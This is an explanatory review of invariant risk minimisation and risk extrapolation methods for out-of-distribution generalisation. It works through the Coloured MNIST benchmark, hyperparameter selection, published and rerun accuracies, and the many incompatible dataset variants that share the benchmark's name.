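# Reproducibility of invariance-based methods for out-of-distribution generalisation on benchmark datasets

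## What do invariance methods try to learn, and how does Coloured MNIST test them?

Invariance-based methods train a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies on patterns that hold in all of them. The aim is to keep its predictions accurate on data unlike its training set. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced a closely related method, risk extrapolation (REx). The most familiar evidence for both comes from Coloured MNIST, a small image task in which a model must sort handwritten digits by shape, while colour is an easier clue that stops working at test time.

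Results on this task vary widely. Even within the 2020 paper, the usual form of REx scores 68.7% in one experiment called Coloured MNIST and 52.1% in another with the same name, where guessing gives 50%. To tell whether the lower figure means that the method failed, we need to know what the method computes and which predictors score well on the task.

### Environments and spurious features

Supervised learning usually assumes that the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on come from the same distribution. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) points out that this assumption often fails. The model then has to make predictions on data from a distribution it was not trained on, and doing this well is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

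Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs can reach a low error by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel", but it will then mislabel a cow on a beach. The training itself worked, since grass did predict cows in those photographs.

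Now suppose the photographs come from two countries. In the first, 80% of the cow pictures show pasture; in the second, 90% do. Each country is an environment, meaning one of several data sources or conditions for the same task (many papers say "domain"). Cows have the same shape in both countries, but the link between cows and grass, though strong in both, is stronger in the second. Grass is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label changes between environments. In a third country, cows might be kept on beaches, and the small difference between the first two countries is the only hint in the data that the link could fail there.

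The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does not use the hint. It pools all the examples and minimises the average loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. This average cannot be used to tell a steady clue from one that merely works well overall.

A small numerical model by Arjovsky and colleagues shows why ERM relies on unstable correlations. A variable $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has a variance $\sigma^2$ that differs between environments, while the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has slope 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ is. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2=10$ these are about 0.09 and 0.91, and with $\sigma^2=20$ about 0.05 and 0.95. The second regression fits better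 (at $\sigma^2=10$ its mean squared error is about 0.9, against 10 for $X_1$ alone), so ERM ends up close to it. But its coefficients change with $\sigma^2$, and its error can grow without limit in an environment where something else sets the value of $X_2$. Stability alone is not enough, however, because a regression on no variables is also stable but does not help predict $Y$.

Formally, the aim is a predictor $f$ with a low loss in the worst environment that could arise:

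$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Here the risk $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ in environment $e$. Nobody can compute this maximum, because $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes unobserved environments. Invariance methods instead use a measurable substitute, stability across the training environments. They assume that a relation that is stable across these environments will remain stable in new ones, and that one that shifts a little may shift much more.

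### IRM and the penalty that approximates it

IRM treats a model as two parts in sequence. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The principle is to find features for which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. If $\Phi$ keeps the grass, no such classifier exists, because the right amount of confidence to place in grass differs between the two countries. If $\Phi$ keeps only the animal's shape, one classifier serves both. As an optimisation problem:

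$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The left-hand part is the total training loss. The constraint requires $w$ to be the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately. The problem therefore has two levels, because checking one candidate $\Phi$ means solving another optimisation problem in every environment. Training a neural network goes through many such candidates.

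Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty, and the obvious penalty did not work. One could measure the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment. In the linear case, though, as $\Phi$ shrinks the spurious variable towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient on it, so the distance jumps at exactly the solution one is looking for. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ instead, which changes smoothly and, for convex losses, vanishes exactly when $w$ is optimal. That left a loophole. Shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged and drives the gradient towards zero. So they fixed $w$ at the number 1.0 and let $\Phi$ be the entire model. The result is IRMv1, the version that nearly everyone means when they report results for IRM:

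$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big( R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. With $\lambda=0$ the formula reduces to ERM.

When a model outputs log-odds, as two-class classifiers usually do, multiplying every output by $w$ makes all its predictions more confident or all of them less confident. The gradient measures how this adjustment changes the loss, so the penalty is zero when, in each training environment, no such adjustment would lower the loss. This condition is much weaker than the original constraint, which compares $w$ with every other classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models and sufficiently diverse training environments, invariance in training carries over to unseen environments. They left the question open for nonlinear models, including the networks they trained on Coloured MNIST.

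### REx looks only at the losses

REx does without the split into representation and classifier. A model that leans on grass will do better in the country where grass is the more reliable sign, so unequal losses are a symptom of a spurious feature. V-REx, the usual form, adds the variance of the losses to their sum:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta)=\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

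Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $m$ is the number of training environments and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The variance is the mean squared deviation, with division by $m$. A model can reduce it by doing worse in the easier environment, and giving up a spurious feature often has this effect.

MM-REx, the minimax form, minimises the largest weighted sum of the training environments' losses, where the weights add up to 1 and none may fall below a chosen $\lambda_{\min}$. With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, this is worst-case training, which minimises the loss in the worst training environment. With a negative $\lambda_{\min}$, the sum reaches beyond the training environments in the direction in which they already differ, which is why the method is called "extrapolation". For two environments, it is equivalent to a penalty on the absolute difference between the losses. *Out-of-Distribution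 Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* recommends V-REx over MM-REx because it is simpler and more stable.

Equal losses are the right target only if the environments are equally hard. If one environment has noisier labels, even a perfect predictor has a higher loss there. The 2020 paper reports that REx does badly in such cases, while IRM handles them. Coloured MNIST avoids this problem because its labels are equally noisy in every environment.

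### How to build Coloured MNIST

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem that includes a misleading cue.

1. Give each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The outcome is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
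4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment, which is usually called the reversed environment.

A model that reads every digit perfectly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in every environment, because step 2 leaves 75% of the labels unchanged. A model that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85% since the two are equal in size, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A model that always gives the same answer is right about 50% of the time. Using shape and colour together can't beat 85% in training either, because the best guess follows the colour whenever the two disagree. Training accuracy above 85% means that the network has begun to memorise individual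 images, and the 2020 paper used it as a sign of memorisation.

The label noise in step 2 makes colour a better clue than shape during training. Without it, shape would be right 100% of the time and ordinary training would gain little from relying on colour. It also matters that the images are coloured after the noise is added. If colour were based on the provisional label, it would match the final label in only 70% and 65% of cases in the two training environments, and shape would be the better clue.

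In the reversed environment, a test accuracy near 75% therefore indicates fairly clearly that the model uses shape, and one near 10% that it uses colour. An accuracy around 50% is ambiguous, because a model can reach it by always giving the same answer or by using a mixture of shape and colour. A score well above 75% is a bad sign, because predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests gets 90% at test and 15% in training. For this reason, the 2020 paper's hyperparameter search for REx excluded runs with higher accuracy at test than in training.

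Real networks misclassify some digits, so their accuracy falls slightly below the 75% ceiling. In the 2019 experiments, the greyscale baseline, which is ERM trained on the same digits without colour, reached 73.0% test accuracy.

### A worked example with log loss

The effect of the two penalties can be worked out by hand for three simple predictors. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the correct label. The first predictor goes by colour and is always 85% confident, which matches how often colour is right over the two training environments together. Where colour disagrees with the label in 10% of cases, its average loss is

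$$-0.9\ln 0.85-0.1\ln 0.15\approx 0.336,$$

and where colour disagrees in 20% of cases the same calculation gives 0.509. The second predictor goes by shape with 75% confidence, and the third answers 50–50 for every image.

| Predictor | Loss at 10% disagreement | Loss at 20% disagreement | Sum | Variance (V-REx) | Summed squared gradient (IRMv1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.845 | 0.0075 | 0.015 |
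| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |

ERM considers only the sum, which is 0.279 lower for colour than for shape. V-REx adds the variance penalty, so its objective is lower for shape than for colour once $\beta\times 0.0075$ exceeds 0.279, which happens when $\beta$ passes about 37.

The IRMv1 penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to $w$ at $w=1.0$, summed over the environments. The colour predictor's 85% confidence corresponds to log-odds of $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.735$, and the gradient is 1.735 times the difference between the actual rate at which colour and label disagree and the 15% that this confidence implies. The gradient is −0.087 in the 10% environment, where the predictor is too cautious, and +0.087 in the 20% environment, where it is too confident. The squares add up to about 0.015, so the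 penalty weight must exceed about 19 for IRMv1 to prefer the shape predictor. The shape predictor's penalty is zero because its 75% confidence is correct in both environments.

The V-REx threshold is exactly twice the IRMv1 threshold because V-REx averages two squares where IRMv1 adds them, and the squares are the same in this example. The colour predictor's two losses also lie 0.087 above and below their mean, so both penalties are computed from that number. This close agreement is particular to the example, but it suggests why two methods with such different motivations can behave alike on this task.

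MM-REx shows the extrapolation directly. With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, only the worse training loss counts, and it is lower for the colour predictor (0.509) than for the shape predictor (0.562). The shape predictor has the lower objective once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below about −0.3. At $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, the colour predictor's losses are weighted by 8 in the 20% environment and −7 in the 10% environment. Since $8\times 0.2-7\times 0.1=0.9$, the weighted sum equals its loss in the reversed environment. Choosing −7 for this reason would require knowing the test environment.

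This comparison covers only three predictors, and a neural network can learn many others. For instance, it can combine colour and shape, predicting with about 94% confidence when they agree and following colour with 65% confidence when they disagree. The summed training loss of that rule is only 0.709, and shape alone has a lower objective only when the penalty weight exceeds about 89 for V-REx or 62 for IRMv1. A network can also use colour only slightly. The thresholds of 37 and 19 are therefore not recommended settings, but they give a sense of scale. The search for REx and IRM settings in the 2020 paper covered penalty weights from 100 to 1,000,000, all above the thresholds computed here.

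The last row of the table matters most for anyone trying to repeat these experiments, because the constant predictor also has zero penalty under both methods. Its losses are equal, and its log-odds are zero, so rescaling them by $w$ changes nothing. Only the ordinary loss term separates it from the shape predictor, by 0.26, and that term has little influence on training when the penalty weight is many thousands. Arjovsky and colleagues noted that a representation which maps every input to zero escapes the penalty, and argued that the loss term would rule it out. This is true at the minimum of the objective, but training may not reach that minimum. The 2020 paper found that a strong penalty early in training pushes the network towards constant output, which is known as collapse.

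### Three ways to repeat an experiment

When someone repeats a Coloured MNIST experiment and gets a different number, the first thing to establish is what they repeated.

A rerun uses the original authors' code. If the rerun fails, the likely causes are random seeds, software versions, hardware, or settings that the authors used but did not publish. A misreading of the paper is an unlikely cause because the code contains the authors' own version of the method.

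A reimplementation runs the same experiment with newly written code, so misreadings and details the paper omits can affect the result. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a public code repository, is one example. Its author worked from the paper after failing to find the official code, which was already online. After many attempts, the reimplementation came close to the published accuracies, but training remained unstable across random seeds. The most common failure was collapse, with accuracy stuck at 50% in every environment. Starting with a penalty weight of zero and raising it gradually helped most. The official code does something similar, but raises the weight in a sudden jump. The IRMv1 formula does not specify this schedule, so a programmer could implement the formula correctly and still not reproduce the result.

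Implementations sometimes change the formula slightly. GOOD, a software library for out-of-distribution experiments on graph data, includes a version of V-REx that adds the variance to the mean of the losses, whereas the 2020 paper adds it to their sum. GOOD also uses a standard variance function that divides by $m-1$ by default, where the paper divides by $m$. With two equally large environments, the first difference halves the loss term and the second doubles the penalty. In the worked example, the threshold drops from about 37 to about 9. Both versions are valid, but a penalty weight copied from the paper to GOOD makes the penalty four times as strong relative to the loss.

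A changed experiment alters the task, the data or the information available to the method. It may be sound, but a different result does not contradict the original one. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) keeps the digit rule, the 25% label noise and the reversed test environment, but has colour disagree with the label in 10% of the first half of the training data and 40% of the second half. Colour then matches the label 75% of the time on average, as often as shape does. A colour-only and a shape-only predictor therefore have the same average training loss, so any positive V-REx weight favours shape. *GRIT* (2025) keeps the original colour disagreement rates of 10%, 20% and 90%, but sets aside 10,000 digits for validation and supplies 256 pairs of images that show the same digit in both colours. A method that uses those pairs gets direct evidence that colour can change while the label stays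 the same, whereas IRM and REx must infer this from the difference between the 10% and 20% training environments.

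## What did the original papers report, and did others get the same numbers?

In 2019, ten runs of IRM on Coloured MNIST averaged 66.9% accuracy in the reversed environment. Three years later, another team ran nearly the same code and got 65.6%. The method's best-known result can therefore be reproduced with the original settings. But the search that chose those settings used the test labels, and a programmer who started from new code had far more trouble reproducing the result.

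### The published results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained each model ten times and reported mean accuracies with standard deviations. ERM reached 87.4 ± 0.2% in training and 17.1 ± 0.6% in the reversed test environment. IRM reached 70.8 ± 0.9% and 66.9 ± 2.5%, and the greyscale baseline, which had no colour information, reached 73.5 ± 0.2% and 73.0 ± 0.4%. IRM was therefore about 17 points less accurate than ERM in training and about 50 points more accurate at test, where it was still 6 points below the greyscale baseline.

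The difference between IRM's training and test accuracy gives a rough idea of how much it still used colour. Colour's agreement with the label is 75 points lower in the test set than in training, and IRM's accuracy was 3.9 points lower. If colour explains the whole fall, IRM was about 3.9/0.75 ≈ 5 points more accurate on images whose colour agreed with the label than on the rest. Memorising training images would also raise training accuracy, so the true figure may be smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that the relation between the network's output and the label still differed between environments, mostly at extreme outputs, where they suspected there were too few examples to estimate it well.

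In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2021), the conference version of the 2020 paper, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues replaced the IRMv1 penalty with REx and kept all other settings. V-REx reached 68.7 ± 0.9% test accuracy and MM-REx reached 66.1 ± 1.5%. Worst-case training, which is MM-REx without the extrapolation, reached 22.3 ± 4.6%, so giving more weight to the harder training environment was evidently not enough to make the network ignore colour.

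The REx table also lists IRM, ERM and the greyscale baseline, but these figures, including the spreads, match the 2019 ones to the last digit. They were almost certainly copied, so the 66.9% for IRM in both papers would be the result of one experiment.

V-REx's average is 1.8 points higher than IRM's. This gap is smaller than IRM's standard deviation of 2.5 points, so a single run of each method could easily rank them in the opposite order. If the V-REx average also comes from ten runs, the standard error of the difference (its expected chance variation) is about 0.8 points. The gap is about 2.1 times that, which is borderline evidence of a small advantage. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reasonably describes the performance of the three methods as similar.

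### Where the settings came from

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, list the settings behind the IRM result and report that they came from a random search of 50 trials. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the ranges:

| Setting | Search range | Selected value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden width (units per layer) | 64 to 511 | 390 |
| Weight of the L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.00110794568 |
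| Learning rate | about 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.0004898536566546834 |
| Warm-up, in steps | 50 to 250 | 190 |
| Penalty weight after warm-up | 100 to 1,000,000 | 91257.18613115903 |

Training lasted 501 steps with batches of 25,000 images, the size of a whole training environment. During warm-up the penalty weight was 1.

The IRM search kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the two training environments and the test environment. Networks that rely on colour do worst at test, so the rule in effect ranks them by test accuracy, which is oracle selection. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the ERM networks' settings arbitrarily, without such a search. This favours IRM in the comparison, but tuning ERM would probably not have closed the 50-point gap, because relying on colour gives a lower training loss.

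In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues used strikethrough to mark results that came from tuning on the test set, and called it methodologically inappropriate to assume access to the test environment. Their own tuning is a little easier to defend than IRM's, because they reused IRM's settings without searching for ones that suited REx. But those settings still carry information from the test set, because they include a warm-up length and a penalty weight that had already worked on the same task for a penalty that behaves much like V-REx.

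How much does oracle selection damage the 66.9% figure? Picking the best of 50 noisy scores produces a number that is too high, because the winner was partly lucky. Running the winning settings again with fresh random seeds removes most of that luck, and an average over fresh runs is an honest estimate of what those settings achieve. It doesn't tell us whether anyone could have found them without test labels. (The 52.1% result for V-REx comes from a protocol that chooses settings using training environments only.)

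### Why 91257.18613115903 is a warning sign

The penalty weight has sixteen digits because it came from a search, not from reasoning about the problem. The search drew the exponent at random between 2 and 6, got about 4.96, and the code recorded 10 to that power. The extra digits do no harm, but readers need to know how the search scored its candidates.

The size of the selected penalty weight is a bigger concern. In the worked example with log loss, IRMv1 favoured shape over colour once the weight passed about 19. The selected weight is almost 5,000 times larger, and at that strength the penalty also reacts to chance differences between the two training sets.

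The shape predictor's penalty is zero in theory, but not on a finite training set. The label noise leaves 75% of labels unflipped on average, but in a sample of 25,000 images that share typically varies by about 0.27 percentage points. The two environments therefore differ slightly, and no single confidence level is exactly right for both. Even with the best compromise, the summed squared gradient averages about 0.000009, which becomes a penalty of about 0.8 when multiplied by the penalty weight of 91,257. The shape predictor's ordinary loss is only 0.26 lower than that of a constant predictor. So on a typical finite training set, the constant predictor can score better than the shape predictor on the IRMv1 objective.

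*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows the same effect in a simplified version of the task with two binary inputs. With exact probabilities, IRMv1 finds an invariant predictor. When the label-noise rates differ by about a percentage point or less between environments, as they might in a finite sample, the results at first look much the same as the penalty weight rises, but then the solution abruptly switches to constant output.

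A network could do things these simple predictors can't, such as using a trace of colour to balance its two losses. Still, the calculation suggests that a good result at this penalty weight depends on where training starts and when it stops, as well as on the objective. Krueger and colleagues found that REx and IRM are quite sensitive to hyperparameters, above all the timing of the penalty. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that IRM methods that work in typical settings get much worse with a slightly larger model or less training data.

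*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports 100 repetitions of the original task, with settings drawn from the 2019 ranges and new training splits. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM across these draws, so the winning configuration was not entirely a fluke. The results can't be compared with the 66.9% because the repetitions used squared loss and were judged on test loss. The run with the lowest training objective did notably worse at test than a constant predictor, so the training data did not identify the good settings.

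### A reimplementation from the paper alone

The GitHub user reiinakano created the repository *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* on 25 August 2019, having missed the official code released about two months earlier. This reimplementation eventually reached more than 70% accuracy in training and more than 60% at test.

Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look, even though they seem close to the published ones. The repository gives no average over its unstable runs. Reiinakano also stopped each run once accuracy in every environment, including the test environment, was acceptable. When accuracy fluctuates during training, stopping this way records a good accuracy that might not have lasted. The 2019 figures, by contrast, are averages for a fixed training length.

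Reiinakano admitted that this was bad practice, but *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that no principled stopping rule based on the training environments was found. The suggested remedy was a separate validation environment, but that would require at least four environments (two for training, one for validation and one for testing), and the standard task has three.

Some of reiinakano's runs collapsed because the penalty was too strong. With too weak a penalty, the network behaved like ERM, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% at test. A correct implementation produces either result at the wrong penalty strength, so a programmer who sees one hasn't necessarily made an error in the formula.

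### Reruns with the original code

Ramé and colleagues ran the cleanest check because they needed baselines for a new method, Fishr. It penalises differences between environments in the variance of the gradients, which are calculated for each training example and used to adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss. To test Fishr, they put their penalty into the IRM code, left the rest almost unchanged and kept the settings in the table above. They also ran ERM, IRM and V-REx themselves, ten times each, instead of copying the published numbers.

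IRM reached a test accuracy of 65.6 ± 1.8%, 1.3 points below the 2019 figure and well within what chance would produce. V-REx reached 67.2 ± 1.5%, 1.5 points below the earlier result. That difference is somewhat larger than chance usually produces between two ten-run averages, but too small to affect any practical conclusion. One possible cause is the scale of the penalty. Ramé and colleagues describe the two-environment V-REx penalty as the squared difference between the losses, which is four times their variance, so the same penalty weight may not have had the same strength.

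V-REx again beat IRM, this time by 1.6 points. Because the gap was nearly the same in both sets of runs, V-REx probably has a real but small advantage at these settings. The runs don't show which method would do better if each were tuned separately.

Oddly, ERM's result changed most. Ramé and colleagues measured 14.0 ± 0.7%, compared with 17.1 ± 0.6% in 2019, and the gap is much larger than the variation between runs. They used IRM's settings for ERM too, which may differ from the settings chosen arbitrarily in 2019. Baselines need the same documentation as new methods, even when the difference is too small to affect the conclusion, as it is here.

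Ramé and colleagues then tested the trained networks on digits with the colour removed, which the earlier papers had not reported for these models. The ERM network scored 71.0%, V-REx 68.6% and IRM 66.1%. So ordinary training (ERM) had taught the network to recognise shapes at least as well as the invariance methods had, and its poor score on the coloured test set came from relying on colour over shape. On this task, the penalties help only by stopping the network from using colour.

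This extra test also helps with the Fishr results, which look better than they are. Ramé and colleagues tried the penalty on different parts of the network:

| Fishr penalty applied to | Training | Test | Test without colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| All weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Feature layers only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

The network in the last row had partly learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggests. By the calculation used for IRM above, it was about 11 points less accurate on images whose colour agreed with the label. Its 73.8% exceeds the greyscale baseline from 2019, but without colour it does no better than the other two. It also scores 8 points higher at test than in training, so the search for REx settings would have excluded it. Fishr on the final classifier has the most balanced scores, and its 69.5% is still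 above both IRM and V-REx.

### The same settings on a changed task

Ramé and colleagues also repeated the experiment without the 25% label noise, again with the settings selected for IRM. ERM now had little to gain from using colour and reached 91.8% at test. V-REx and Fishr, the latter applied to the final classifier, both reached 95.3%. IRM scored 82.2%, so removing the label noise turned its 50-point advantage over ERM into a deficit of almost 10 points. The 2019 result concerned noisy labels, so this does not contradict it, but it shows that IRM's advantage may not carry over to a similar task.

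*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reported that the official IRM code did no better than ERM on its own coloured digits, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. The data had two labels and two colours per label. In one design, four environments each used a fixed colour for each label. In the other, two environments mixed each label's colours 60:40 and 40:60. If each colour belongs to only one label, as this description suggests, colour identifies the label perfectly in every training environment. An invariance penalty then has no change in that relation to detect, so the code may have worked as intended.

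No study appears to have been published specifically to repeat the original IRM or REx experiments. The nearest is Hofland's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, but it addresses the broader question of when REx works. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) covers seven IRM variants and seven datasets, and proposes testing in more varied environments to measure invariance properly. The Fishr result of 73.8% supports that proposal, since a test with colour agreement at, say, 50% and 90% would have exposed the reversed use of colour.

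The table below lists the results for the standard task with label noise. Spreads are the ± values from the papers, in percentage points.

| Method | Source | Code | Test accuracy | Spread | Origin of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Arjovsky and colleagues | Original | 17.1% | 0.6 | Arbitrary choice |
| IRM | Arjovsky and colleagues | Original | 66.9% | 2.5 | Oracle selection from 50 random trials |
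| Greyscale baseline | Arjovsky and colleagues | Original | 73.0% | 0.4 | Arbitrary choice |
| V-REx | Krueger and colleagues | IRM setup, new penalty | 68.7% | 0.9 | IRM's settings |
| MM-REx | Krueger and colleagues | IRM setup, new penalty | 66.1% | 1.5 | IRM's settings |
| IRM | *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* | New | Over 60% | Not given; unstable across seeds | Manual tuning, early stopping on test accuracy |
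| ERM | Ramé and colleagues | Original, nearly unchanged | 14.0% | 0.7 | IRM's settings |
| IRM | Ramé and colleagues | Original, nearly unchanged | 65.6% | 1.8 | IRM's settings |
| V-REx | Ramé and colleagues | Original, new penalty | 67.2% | 1.5 | IRM's settings |
| Fishr, final classifier | Ramé and colleagues | Original, new penalty | 69.5% | 1.0 | IRM's settings |

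## Do papers that say "Coloured MNIST" use the same task?

Papers that say "Coloured MNIST" do not all use the same task. At least nine datasets have that name or a slight variation of it, not counting those built to expose a flaw in a particular objective. Some differ from the 2019 original only in image size or in the number of digits. Others change the label rule or the noise so much that an accuracy of 75% means something quite different. On the original task, that accuracy suggests that a model uses shape and ignores colour.

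### Same rates, different digits and images

The official IRM code takes MNIST's 60,000 training digits, divides 50,000 of them between the two training environments and colours the other 10,000 for the reversed environment. It uses neither MNIST's test set nor a validation set. It shrinks each image from 28×28 to 14×14 pixels and stores it in two channels, one for red and one for green.

DomainBed is a 2020 software testbed that compares generalisation methods using the same datasets, search budgets and selection rules. Its version of Coloured MNIST keeps the original label rule, label noise and colour rates, but divides all 70,000 MNIST digits among the three environments, leaves the images at 28×28 pixels, and holds out a fifth of each environment for validation. Each environment is also used in turn as the test set, so a DomainBed average covers accuracy in all three environments, not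 just the reversed one.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) also keeps the original rates. Each training environment has 30,000 digits instead of 25,000, the images are at full resolution, and the test environment uses the 10,000 official test digits. These changes are small, but a penalty weight tuned on one version may not suit another, because larger environments differ less by chance.

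The revised *GRIT* also keeps the recipe, but a frozen CLIP encoder, a network pretrained on captioned images, first turns each picture into 512 numbers, and the methods train only a linear classifier on top. Over ten runs, ERM averaged 17.0% at test, IRMv1 59.9% and V-REx 54.8%. The ERM figure is almost the same as in 2019, but V-REx is about 14 points below its published 68.7% and now scores lower than IRMv1. Because the input, the classifier, the batch size and the selection rule all changed together, this is not a failed reproduction. *GRIT* warns against comparing its absolute accuracies with those on the original benchmark.

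Its validation set is well designed because it makes selection favour shape without any test labels. It contains 10,000 digits, each coloured three times, with colour disagreeing with the label at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The main selection rule keeps the model with the highest minimum accuracy over the three versions. A shape-only model scores 75%. A colour-only model scores at least 80% at the first two rates, so it would be selected if only those were used, but its accuracy drops to 70% at the third, so the shape-only model is selected instead. However, this design requires an extra environment that the original task lacks.

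### When shape becomes the better clue

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the original task ColoredMNIST-025, after its 25% label noise. They also use a variant with 10% label noise, ColoredMNIST-01. In this variant, colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test.

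A shape-only rule is now right 90% of the time in both training and test, while a colour-only rule is right 77.5% of the time in training and 10% at test. So shape is the better clue even for a method that only minimises average loss.

When shape and colour predict different labels in ColoredMNIST-01, the best guess follows shape. In the pooled training data, shape is right and colour wrong in 0.90 × 0.225 ≈ 20% of cases, while colour is right and shape wrong in 0.10 × 0.775 ≈ 8%. In the original task, these figures are 11% and 21%, so the best guess follows colour. An ideal ERM model would therefore score 90% in the reversed environment of ColoredMNIST-01 and 10% in that of the original, even though the training method is the same.

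ColoredMNIST-01 therefore no longer tests whether a method can give up the more predictive clue. ERM may still use colour there, but mainly to adjust its confidence. It would be about 97% confident when shape and colour agree and 72% confident when they don't, but it would give the same answer in both cases. This dependence on colour would show up in test loss but not in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the switch. For a simplified two-layer network, they proved that ERM learns both features at once, but that the spurious feature grows faster throughout training if label noise exceeds the average colour disagreement. The original task meets this condition, with 25% label noise and 15% average colour disagreement. Their data model is symmetric in the two features, so swapping their roles implies that the invariant feature grows faster in ColoredMNIST-01, where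 label noise is 10% and average colour disagreement is 22.5%.

Real networks do not switch from colour to shape exactly where the two rates cross. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, ERM still relied on colour when colour and shape predicted the training labels equally well. Its learned features formed a red cluster and a green cluster in a two-dimensional map, and its accuracy collapsed in the reversed environment. Colour is presumably easier to learn, so shape has to predict the label clearly better before a network prefers it. Shape evidently does so when there is no label noise, the setting in which Ramé and colleagues measured 91.8% accuracy for ERM.

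*Deceptive Risk Minimization* also gives its own method one ordered sequence of images and no environment labels, while it gives IRM the points where the colour rate changes. Similar scores for the two therefore come from different amounts of information.

### Variants with a different kind of label

*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) uses a ten-class task in which the model predicts the digit. Whether the digit is even or odd affects only its colour. In the larger environment, with 60,000 images, 75% of even digits are red and 75% of odd digits are green. In the smaller one, with 10,000 images, the pattern reverses. The paper adds no label noise.

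Colour is nearly useless here. The best colour-only rule for the larger environment answers "2" for red and "1" for green. Based on the published digit counts, it is right 15.8% of the time there and 5.3% of the time in the smaller environment, while reading the digit gives 100% in both. Behnam and Wang report 85% for IRM and 95.5% for V-REx. Comparing these scores with the original 66.9% and 68.7% would suggest large improvements that don't exist. The scores also appear under "perfect" interventions, which the appendix defines as colouring every even digit red and every odd digit green in the first environment, so even this one paper uses the name "Coloured MNIST" for more than one set of colouring rates.

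It is also unclear what effect the invariance penalties could have. The listed training and test sets are the same sizes as the two environments. If training used only the larger environment, V-REx had a single loss, so its variance penalty was zero and the method was equivalent to ERM. If training used both, the test colours had already appeared in training. The comparison has no ERM row, which might help to show which set-up was used.

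*Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws its Coloured MNIST images from four hidden types. Each type has a usual label and a usual colour, each with 95% probability, and its own mixture of digits. The usual pairings are red with 0, green with 1, red with 1 and green with 0. Only the mix of types changes between environments. Colour agrees with the label (red for 0, green for 1) in 89%, 82%, 74%, 58%, 42% and 26% of images in the six training environments, so the link is already reversed in the last two. At test, they agree in 11% of images.

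Digit shape does not reliably predict the label in this dataset. The types share many digits, so a 7, for example, is equally likely to have either label. The digit-only rule that best fits the pooled training data is right 57% of the time on that data and 47% at test. Even a digit-only rule fitted to the test labels would reach only 66%. IRM scored 74.7%, so it must have used colour together with the digit. On the original task, that score would suggest that the model had learned to ignore colour.

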